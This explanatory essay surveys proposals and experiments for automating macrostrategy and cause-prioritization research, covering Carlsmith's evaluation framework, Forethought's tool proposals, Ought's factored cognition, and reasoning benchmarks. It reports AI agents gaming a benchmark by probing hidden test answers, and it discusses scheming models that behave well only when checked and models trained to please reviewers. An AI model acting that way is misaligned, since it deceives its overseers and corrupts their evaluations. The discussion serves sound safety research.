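# Can AI do macrostrategy and cause-prioritization research?

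## Carlsmith's and Forethought's plans for automating research that cannot be tested

Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale developments and choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. One question is whether governments worried about advanced AI should try to slow its development or speed up the technologies that would make it safer. Cause prioritization is research that compares problems, such as malaria and pandemics, to decide where extra resources do the most good. For example, a foundation might need to decide whether to spend its next ten million dollars on mosquito nets or on a system for detecting new viruses. Philosophers, economists and charity researchers do this work today, and some of them want to know whether AI could do it.

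Developers make a language model better at a task by having it attempt the task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. This works for programming because code either passes its tests or fails them. It works up to a point for mosquito nets, because a trial can compare deaths in villages with and without nets. It does not work for the virus-spotting system, which may guard against a pandemic that never comes or comes in forty years, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the foundation had bought nets instead. People's values also differ, so two people who agreed on every consequence could still disagree about how to weigh a death prevented next year against a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe decades away. The only score left is the opinion of whoever reads the answer, and a model that learns from readers' opinions may simply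 learn to impress readers.

### Three ways of checking research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through this difficulty for a neighbouring subject, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. His *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) starts from a race between two feedback loops, a capability loop in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and a safety loop in which AI speeds up the work that keeps AI safe. If only the capability loop runs, a few slow human researchers must keep pace with a very large number of fast machines, and Carlsmith expects them to lose.

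So Carlsmith wants AI to do alignment research. A month later, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he asked what could go wrong. (He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which he speaks only for himself.) The failure he discusses most is that people may be unable to tell whether the AI's research is any good. How serious this is depends on the field, and he sorts fields by how people check the work.

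In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" fields, researchers can judge work by one clear measure, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Much of AI development relies on such measures. "Normal science" includes fields like biology and physics, and Carlsmith also puts mathematics and logic here. Its questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether an explanation fits the other data, but researchers can run another experiment or check the steps of a mathematical argument. He thinks these sciences have made a great deal of progress, and that experts broadly agree about what counted as progress.

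Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean research that people must judge mainly by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle it in time. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Events will eventually settle a forecast about 2050, but too late for anyone who must act on it today. The term refers to how research can be checked, not to the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual leap, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

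Carlsmith worries about conceptual research because he thinks humans have disagreed widely and persistently in it. He grants that analytic philosophers agree fairly well on which papers are good, even when they dispute the conclusions, but he still finds this level of agreement worryingly low. He is unsure how much this will matter in practice. The AI systems of early 2025 already seemed to him better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for lab experiments, so he can imagine AI automating it more easily than experimental science.

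One reader of *AI for AI safety* complained that Carlsmith categorizes the dangers in that essay by the objections people currently make rather than by the ways real systems will fail. His division of fields by how they check their results is less open to that complaint, because whether a field has experiments or proofs doesn't depend on what people are arguing about.

### Mathematics as the contrast case

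Two mathematical results from 2026 show how valuable a reliable check is. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18, according to OpenAI (October 2026) in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. In November OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central problem in optimization, and Lean verified that proof too, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Because a computer could check both proofs, nobody needed to trust the model that wrote them or find its style convincing.

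The proof checker Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. It could confirm that an argument for slowing AI development was valid, if someone wrote the argument in Lean's language, but this would settle very little, because the people who dispute such arguments mostly dispute the assumptions. Choosing worthwhile questions is a matter of judgement even in mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but objects that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians are after. Macrostrategy consists largely of judging assumptions and choosing questions, which proof checkers can't do.

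### Judging the work and judging its maker

Without a checker of that kind, people can still evaluate work in two ways. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation relies on what is known about whoever or whatever produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is sound can try to follow the physics, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith points out that most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one so detailed. A vastly cleverer suspect could invent one, so the same alibi from them would be much weaker evidence. Research reviewers also rely on what they know about the source. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get things right, but they may not have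 that reason with an AI system.

The simplest output-focused method is for experts to read the research. Beyond that lies scalable oversight, the family of methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone. Carlsmith lists these:

- Imitation: train an AI on human verdicts, so that it can judge far more work than people have time to read.
- Decomposition: split the evaluation into small tasks that people or AI systems can each manage.
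- Debate: have AI systems argue over the points that matter while a person decides who is right.
- Constitutions: write the principles of good evaluation down and have an AI apply them.
- Expensive versions: spend a great deal of AI or human time on a few judgements, then use those as training examples.
- Distillation: train an AI to reproduce the results of any such procedure, and build the next procedure on top of it.

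Carlsmith doesn't know how far these methods go. He suspects that a huge team of average crowd workers could not assess a new result in string theory, however finely the task was divided and however many debates they heard. String theorists might be just as unable to assess superhuman string theory. But Carlsmith is only aiming for AI research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks people have a much better chance of judging.

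Process-focused methods assess how an AI will behave where nobody can check it. One approach is to test how its behaviour generalizes. Suppose physicists can grade problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They train a model on problems of difficulty one and see whether it also does well on difficulty two. If it does, they have some evidence about difficulty three. The other approach, transparency, is to examine a model's internal workings or written reasoning for signs of what it is trying to do. Both approaches are less reliable if the model is scheming (deceiving its overseers in pursuit of power), because a schemer can behave well only where it expects to be checked. Catching or preventing scheming therefore matters more as people rely more on process-focused evidence.

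### From experiments to arguments

Carlsmith's plan relies on alignment research being partly experimental and partly conceptual. In an experiment, researchers might train a model on insecure computer code and find that it misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Conceptual research includes working out what an "agent" is or whether an overall safety strategy makes sense. Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, because its claims can be checked against results. He would then have very large numbers of automated researchers test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

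Carlsmith argues that developers could build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing a lot of it themselves, just as they can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics. He admits that this argument could fail for alignment, because building an AI that can do all of alignment research, including the conceptual part, may require deep new ideas that experiments can't confirm.

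People can't score an answer to an open philosophical question, so the plan relies mainly on scoring methods of judging answers. This requires trying a method on material where people already know what it should find. Carlsmith suggests several sources of such material. Experimenters could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could ask models to forecast events from after their training data ended. They could build a simulated society, have AI predict its future, and run the simulation forward to check. They could also plant mistakes for the method to find.

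In the planted-mistake test, researchers deliberately write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who cannot spot the mistakes, and see whether scalable oversight enables them to. An invented example could start from the argument that reducing the risk of human extinction justifies almost any sacrifice. Suppose the risk this century is 10 per cent and a programme would halve it, adding five percentage points to the chance of survival. If a civilization that survives this century can expect 10,000 more, the programme is worth 5 per cent of 10,000, or 500 expected centuries. This assumes that the risk nearly vanishes after this century. The tester replaces that assumption with a constant risk of 10 per cent per century but leaves the conclusion unchanged. Humanity can then expect to survive 9 centuries without the programme and 9.5 with it, so the programme adds half a century, not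 the 500 centuries in the conclusion.

Readers then receive a mix of doctored and untouched arguments. Some readers work alone, and others get help, perhaps from two models that debate whether the conclusion follows. Because the tester knows where the mistakes are, the tester can easily count the mistakes readers find and the false alarms they raise. If the readers helped by debate find many more mistakes without raising more false alarms, debate has passed a test on philosophical material that didn't require anyone to settle a philosophical question.

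This method is clever, but testers can plant only the mistakes they can think of. In macrostrategy, the serious errors are often omissions that nobody could plant on purpose, such as a consideration that nobody raised or a question framed in the wrong terms. The unaltered arguments may also contain real flaws, and a reader who spots one would be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in conceptual fields, and he would begin with narrow questions on which philosophers largely agree.

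### What carries over to macrostrategy

Carlsmith writes about alignment research, but his diagnosis applies directly to macrostrategy, which combines futurism and philosophy, his own central examples of conceptual research. The two subjects also overlap. In *AI for AI safety*, he names three capacities that AI labour should strengthen: making new AI capabilities safe, restraining development when necessary, and tracking and forecasting how much risk a given kind of development involves. Much macrostrategy consists of that tracking and forecasting.

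The two-stage plan transfers less well to macrostrategy. Alignment researchers can start by automating the large experimental part of their field, but macrostrategy has no comparable part. Macrostrategists would have to borrow methods tested in other fields and hope they still worked. Cause prioritization is easier because some of it can be checked against trials and disease statistics, though comparing malaria with pandemics is still conceptual. Carlsmith also raises two problems for alignment that look at least as bad here. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on, and its experts disagree about which work is excellent, which makes "as good as the top experts" a vague target.

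Carlsmith is less worried about other uses of AI for safety. He thinks forecasting and cybersecurity, for instance, are easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research. That is encouraging for the parts of macrostrategy that researchers can turn into short-term forecasts.

### Forethought's case for building the tools early

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses on what to build and when. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) is an appeal to people who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. It covers tools for negotiation, treaty verification and pandemic monitoring, but the tools closest to macrostrategy are those Forethought calls epistemic. Forecasting tools would warn of new technologies and their implications. Tools for "collective epistemics" would check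 facts and rate how truthful other AI systems are. AI for philosophy would help people reflect on moral questions, or tackle the questions directly, so that humanity avoids subtle, catastrophic moral errors.

Forethought partly agrees with the objection that companies will build these tools anyway once they can, and finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important tool forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or months for commercially attractive tools, but could be many months or even years for tools with weaker incentives. Forethought argues that a few months can be enough when progress is very fast. Suppose AI that helps to design dangerous viruses will arrive in June and AI that screens orders for dangerous DNA will arrive in September. Bringing the screening forward by four months would put it in place in May, before the threat. A group can also speed up a useful tool on its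 own, whereas delaying a harmful one tends to require other people's agreement.

Forethought names several levers:

- Data. Researchers could save working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, so that later models can learn how the work gets done.
- Evaluation schemes. A good benchmark allows automatic training and gives developers something to aim at.
- Scaffolding, the software around a model that organizes its steps and tools. Even if the next model makes it obsolete, it may help during a critical period.
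- Compute. As AI takes over research, whoever allocates computing power decides which tools improve, so persuading those people matters.
- Adoption. A clear interface, a trusted name or a well-prepared institution can bring forward the date at which people actually use a tool.

Forethought concludes that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should make this their focus now, and that more than half may need to later. It reached the 30% figure by using judgement to compare the options. It expects this work to have more leverage than direct technical work, because the tools will steer much larger amounts of AI labour. It also thinks newcomers can contribute more easily than in politics, where people compete for a few positions of influence. The recommendation is itself a cause-prioritization judgement, and nobody has a way to score it.

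The evaluation lever is the weak one, for the reasons Carlsmith gives, and Forethought made the same point a year later. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden expect that as AI does more of the development work, "ground truth", an independent way of telling right from wrong, will become one of the main things in short supply. They think most tools can become fairly useful without it, but the shortage starts to matter when developers try to make a tool excellent, and it matters most in conceptual research. People are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a new framing has clarified a problem or merely feels satisfying, so training AI on what people find helpful could easily teach it to persuade rather than clarify. They worry that humanity might hand the future over to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat digital minds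 that are. They suggest research on self-play, in which a system improves by generating and solving its own problems, if someone can find a version that there is good reason to think leads towards truth, but they say they have no clear picture of the solution.

### Proposals, sketches and pilot projects

Finnveden had been collecting ideas in this area since January 2024. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he proposes an organization modelled on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its reasoning for others to check. The organization would use the best available AI to produce the same kind of report on many more subjects. He hopes that methods developed on subjects with ground truth will carry over to subjects without it. One idea, which he credits to Tom Davidson, is to train AI to recognize arguments that persuade people equally well whether the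 conclusion is true or false. Readers could then learn to distrust that style of argument in ethics, where there are no known answers to check against. Like Carlsmith's plan, this depends on methods transferring between subjects, and it is open to the same doubt.

Later that year, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden separated AI that helps people understand the world from AI that helps them build things. Builders usually get better feedback, can use precise mathematical models more often, work on more self-contained problems and face less politics. Without deliberate effort, AI may therefore get good at building before it gets good at understanding. He suspects, but is not confident, that the reverse order would be safer. One of the remedies he favours is to run experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions whose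 answers are hard to verify.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is an overview of 19 possible tools. Two of them, described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, show how much feedback matters. A forecasting tool would turn a loose question into precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, and return probabilities. It could then learn by comparing those probabilities with what happened. A scenario-planning tool would have AI play the main actors in a situation, with another AI as game master deciding how their moves turn out, and would repeat this hundreds of times to find the turning points. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects every scenario. Testing the tool on historical cases would help somewhat, though Forethought grants that it may still be hard to tell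 whether the tool is modeling real forces or just producing coherent stories.

A practitioner of scenario planning raised a different objection in the comments on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. In this person's experience, much of the value of scenario planning comes from having the relevant people spend time in a room thinking about the future. Officials who receive four finished scenarios from a computer may lose the habit of imagining their own. This is a fairly serious objection for macrostrategy, since some of the value of the research may come from how doing it improves the researchers' own thinking.

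Others have tried to identify what AI systems lack. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, which argues for AI systems capable of sophisticated strategic thinking, notes that Chris Leong has written about "wise AI advisors". According to a comment under *AI for AI safety*, one reason to prefer advisers is that the human taking the advice can make up for their weaknesses. A commenter on *AI for epistemics*, a discussion of a Forethought article, thinks that language models lag in metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, but are improving. The commenter also thinks that humanlike metacognitive skill would reduce slop, which is research output that looks competent and persuasive but is wrong or misses the point. So far, these arguments and expectations are not backed by measurements.

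The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and engineers stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot tools for reasoning and coordination over twelve weeks, from July 14 to October 3, 2025. According to a later reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, and the foundation had not decided whether to run more fellowships. Some of the tools, according to the same reply, may have to wait until people can trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased.

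## Ought's attempt to make reasoning checkable, and the dispute over checking AI research

Automating research only helps if people can check work that they could not have produced as quickly, or perhaps at all. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that this probably holds for alignment research too. If he is right, AI could write most of the research while people judge it.

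### Leike's claim

Leike relies mostly on examples to argue that checking work is easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, checking a solution is much quicker than finding one. Football spectators can tell who is winning, though few could play at that level. People can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers assess their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it took. Leike also expects AI to help with the checking. In one OpenAI experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of a text found 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone.

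His example closest to macrostrategy is academic peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed 62.5 per cent of the time, because both would have accepted one paper in sixteen and rejected nine in sixteen. Two committees can also agree because they overlook the same things.

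Leike acknowledges that evaluation is sometimes harder than generation. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Food supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers have no laboratory and can only take the pills and see how they feel. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't run a piece of code because they suspect it is malicious, rewriting it themselves may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Macrostrategists nearly always lack such feedback, because they can't try out a fifty-year plan to see whether it works.

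He makes a good argument that leaving the research to humans wouldn't avoid this problem. If people can't recognize a sound solution, a human who finds one won't be able to convince anybody either.

Leike is more hopeful overall in the more recent *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), but he reports that his team made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear standard for a good answer, despite working on them for much of 2025. He still thinks an automated alignment researcher is in sight, because many parts of alignment now have a usable score, people can still read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does, and decisions that depend on taste take up very little of his team's time. Models could also try many ideas and let people filter the results. Much of this doesn't help with macrostrategy, where most of the job is deciding what is worth looking into. In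 2022, Leike named prioritization as the part of his work he would least like to hand to models he wasn't sure he could trust.

A paper he co-wrote shows how well the plan can work when there is a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers took far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have taken to devise them, as Leike's claim predicts.

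The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score changed. When the team tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's own production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. In a larger Anthropic study in August 2026, AI agents reduced ten failures such as deception and sycophancy, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That study was also limited to failures that a benchmark could measure.

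### Factored cognition

Where no score exists, Leike's claim holds only if readers can check each step of an argument they could not have devised, and notice when a necessary step is missing. Ought, a non-profit research organization, tried to make the steps small enough for almost anyone to check. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the method as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

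Suppose a charity researcher wants to know whether a trial of a malaria drug was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the staff knew who was getting the real drug. The question splits like this:

- Did the patients know which treatment they were getting?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Does this paragraph mention one?
  - Could patients tell the placebo from the drug?
- Did the staff who measured the results know?
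  - Who prepared the tablets?
  - Who recorded the symptoms?

A person or a model can answer the smallest questions by reading one paragraph. Suppose one paragraph says that nurses prepared the tablets, and another says that the same nurses recorded the symptoms. Together, the answers imply that the overall answer is probably "no", and a reader who doubts this can trace it back to those two paragraphs. A system trained only to get the final answer right might also return "no", but it would give the reader no steps to check.

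In this original form, the method doesn't depend much on Leike's claim, as he points out, because people trust the answer if they trust the steps that built it. In 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's finished work, which is much closer to what a foundation would need if it received a long AI-written report on pandemics.

### Ought's experiments

In its early trials, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organizations. In six of them, participants worked together on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Ought regarded the sessions as a way to improve its methods, not as evidence for or against them. By late 2019, more than 60 participants were contributing over 150 hours a week in total.

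The main experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert. As Ought (2020) describes it, an expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller supporting claims and quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step in isolation and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

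Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51. When judges divided the steps of the full arguments among themselves, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. An accepted claim was therefore very likely to be true, but the method also rejected more than half of the true ones.

Those numbers overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The rule came close to letting the most sceptical judge veto a step. Under a more moderate rule, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true, and the method classified 59 per cent of all claims correctly, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show that arguments with two levels did better than arguments with one, which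 matters because the idea depends on being able to add more levels for harder questions.

Nine false claims got through under the moderate rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and no sentence in the review would have exposed the gap. People who miss a gap like this in an argument about a one-page review will probably miss larger ones in an argument about the next century.

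True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs showing that a film is good without ever saying so, and no short quotation is enough to show it. A good case for working on pandemics might also depend on many considerations that look weak individually. Ought hoped that larger argument trees and written rebuttals would fix these problems, but had not tested either.

### From people to language models, and to Elicit

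Ought wanted language models to take over the small tasks. In its early attempts to have models also split questions into those tasks, they reached 30 per cent accuracy on a set of complicated web questions. It later worked on questions about scientific papers. Staff looked for the step where a chain of model calls went wrong, then split that step further or gave the model more context. This raised accuracy from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 53 to 70 per cent at judging whether patients had kept to their treatment. These gains are substantial, but a careful person could have looked up the answers to these questions.

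Splitting questions also makes a model's stated reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer, according to *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a study from Anthropic. Its researchers compared models that wrote out all their reasoning in one go with models that answered each subquestion separately. Answering separately produced the most faithful reasoning, and accuracy stayed fairly good. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, but any mistake a reader finds in it is one that affected the answer.

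Ought's staff worried that this advantage would not last. They expected that, without better tools for supervising individual steps, systems trained only on final results would eventually perform far better. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found in preliminary runs that agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps did worse than agents that planned their own work. This is only weak evidence against Ought's method, because a fixed sequence of steps isn't a tree of subquestions, but it suggests that the structure people impose so they can follow the work can make the work worse.

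Elicit, the research assistant that Ought built on these ideas, became a separate company in 2023. It searches academic papers, screens them against a user's criteria, extracts details such as sample sizes into a table, and drafts reports with links to the supporting passages. A charity researcher could use it to collect trials of mosquito nets and check each number against its source. This was already the easiest part of cause prioritization to check, and the researcher must still decide how to weigh mosquito nets against pandemic prevention.

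### The objection that the homework is too dangerous to assign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that using AI to do alignment research is a mistake from the start. One reason, in Leike's summary of the view common at MIRI, is that good alignment research requires planning creatively towards goals and understanding how a very capable system would try to gain power. An AI that can do this already has the abilities that make AI dangerous, so people would have to solve the alignment problem before they could safely use the AI to solve it.

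In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that no plan from a powerful AI could be both sufficient to save the world and checkable by people before they act on it. If people understood the problem well enough to tell sound proposals from unsound ones, they would not need the AI so badly. The state of the field partly supports him, since Leike himself says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress.

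Leike answers that much weaker systems can help, and that experiments can show this. His example is an AI that only proves theorems, with a proof checker to catch its mistakes. By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. So AI can clearly do a lot of alignment work before it becomes too dangerous to use. But Yudkowsky's argument is about the hardest part, which these examples don't address. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, also doubts that people will finish that part themselves. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself.

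The argument about ability is weaker for macrostrategy. Comparing mosquito nets with virus detection doesn't require an AI that could take over a country, although working out how an AI or a government might do so comes closer to requiring one. The argument about checking still applies in full. MIRI proposes stopping the development of more powerful AI, but a foundation with money to spend still has to choose between causes, so it has to compare AI advice with the flawed human advice it already gets.

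### Selecting for approval

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the danger is more likely to come from an AI's mistakes than from its plotting. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that early advanced AI will probably produce slop. Developers ask it how to align a much stronger system, it gives a wrong answer that looks right to them, and they act on it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers reward answers that people approve of, and on a hard enough problem a convincing wrong answer is easier to find than a right one.

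Wentworth uses portable air conditioners as an example of misplaced approval. A single-hose model cools the air in front of it but also blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers still rate these machines highly because they feel the cold air and don't think to measure the temperature in the rest of the house. Others, including Christiano, disputed how much efficiency the design loses. But the example is still a problem for Leike, who uses consumer products as evidence that evaluation is easy.

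To illustrate the effect of selection, suppose an AI writes 100 macrostrategy papers, 20 of them sound. Reviewers pass 90 per cent of the sound papers and 30 per cent of the unsound ones.

| | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI learns to please reviewers | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| After, when 60% of unsound papers pass | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 18 of 66 (27%) |

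In the second row, reviewers accept more papers than before, so the research seems to be improving, but a smaller share of the accepted papers is sound. If reviewers accepted all 100 papers unread, 20 per cent would be sound, so review now adds very little. The outcome also depends on how good the AI is. If training to please reviewers also made the AI a better researcher, so that 50 of its 100 papers were sound, reviewers would accept 45 sound papers and 30 unsound ones, and 60 per cent of the accepted papers would be sound. Much of the disagreement between Leike and Wentworth is about which effect will be larger, and nobody can settle it by counting sound papers when the questions have no known answers.

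Carlsmith's target is expert-level rather than superhuman work, which makes this less alarming, because human experts also write unsound papers that get past their colleagues. If AI research is no worse than theirs and arrives much faster, people are better off with it than without it. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that reviewers catch an AI's mistakes as often as a colleague's.

Joshua Clymer, another alignment researcher, answers the charge of slop more directly in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He thinks developers can train an AI on problems that people can grade, and test whether it reasons honestly and carefully on them. If its judgement is at least as trustworthy as that of human researchers, it can then work on unfamiliar problems much as they would, and developers don't have to be able to grade the final research. Universities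 similarly give doctorates to students who go on to work on questions their examiners can't answer. But examiners have long experience of how human students turn out, and nobody has comparable experience with AI researchers.

### Undetected errors in automated research

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, brought these worries together in May 2026. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, assume that the AI agents are not scheming, and argue that automated research could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Human researchers make errors on such tasks too. The paper gives five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to catch:

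- Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would tell the model that it was facing a test.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
- A safety assessment based on AI research may draw on far more results than people could produce, and these may depend on one another in ways that are hard to spot.
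- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

A second opinion doesn't help if the second panel makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented example, a second panel would stop about 19 of the 48 unsound papers that got past the first if its judgement were independent, but none if it were fooled by the same things.

Bowkis and colleagues add that a body of research can mislead even when every paper in it is correct. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten are undermined. Macrostrategy is vulnerable to the same problem, because ten reports in favour of reducing extinction risk may all assume that the risk nearly vanishes after this century.

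This is also a problem for factored cognition. Ought rejected a claim if any step failed, which suits an argument where each step depends on the last. It doesn't help determine how much weight ten overlapping reports should get. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for splitting up evaluation have no good answer to this, and that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement. They think splitting is useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but consider it an open question whether people do. They have a similar doubt about Clymer's proposal to train on easier problems, because if nobody can evaluate the hard task, there is no direct way to measure whether the skill carried over.

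Later experiments have usually corrected scientists' poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon the idea. The paper argues that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. A foundation may likewise have no chance to correct a misjudgement about extinction risk, whereas it can correct one about mosquito nets using later trials.

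The institute's paper also lists steering a research programme among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, which is cause prioritization on a small scale. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when their nine agents, left to choose for themselves, soon crowded into a few approaches. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score. The researchers suggest that trying a wide variety of ideas may matter more than good taste in choosing them. That may be reasonable when every idea gets a score at the end, but a macrostrategist with nine research programmes would still have to judge which had produced useful results.

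## Tests of models on arguments, research proposals and forecasts

Macrostrategists have to judge whether an objection is good, which project deserves the next year of work, and how likely an event is. Researchers have built tests of how well models make all three kinds of judgment. Only forecasts can be checked against an outcome, so tests on arguments and research proposals usually use expert opinion as the answer key.

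### Judging arguments

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, released the Conceptual Reasoning Index with Anthropic in August 2026. Of the benchmarks covered here, it comes closest to testing conceptual research, which people must judge mainly by thinking and arguing. The index combines three tests into a score from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

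| Test | What the model does | Items | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that should fit together | 567 | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 | 20% | about 100 |

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) covers philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and some politics. It relies on the idea that people can often agree about an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, nobody knows for certain whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents can both see that an objection about infinite populations doesn't apply to a version of the theory that covers only finite ones.

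*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

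ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. If one copy of a model puts the chance of a pandemic at 20 per cent, another copy shouldn't put the chance of both a pandemic and a recession at 30 per cent. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model on a subject, but a model can also be consistently wrong. DTBench tests how a model reasons about decisions when others can predict its choices, or when it is dealing with near copies of itself that will probably choose as it does.

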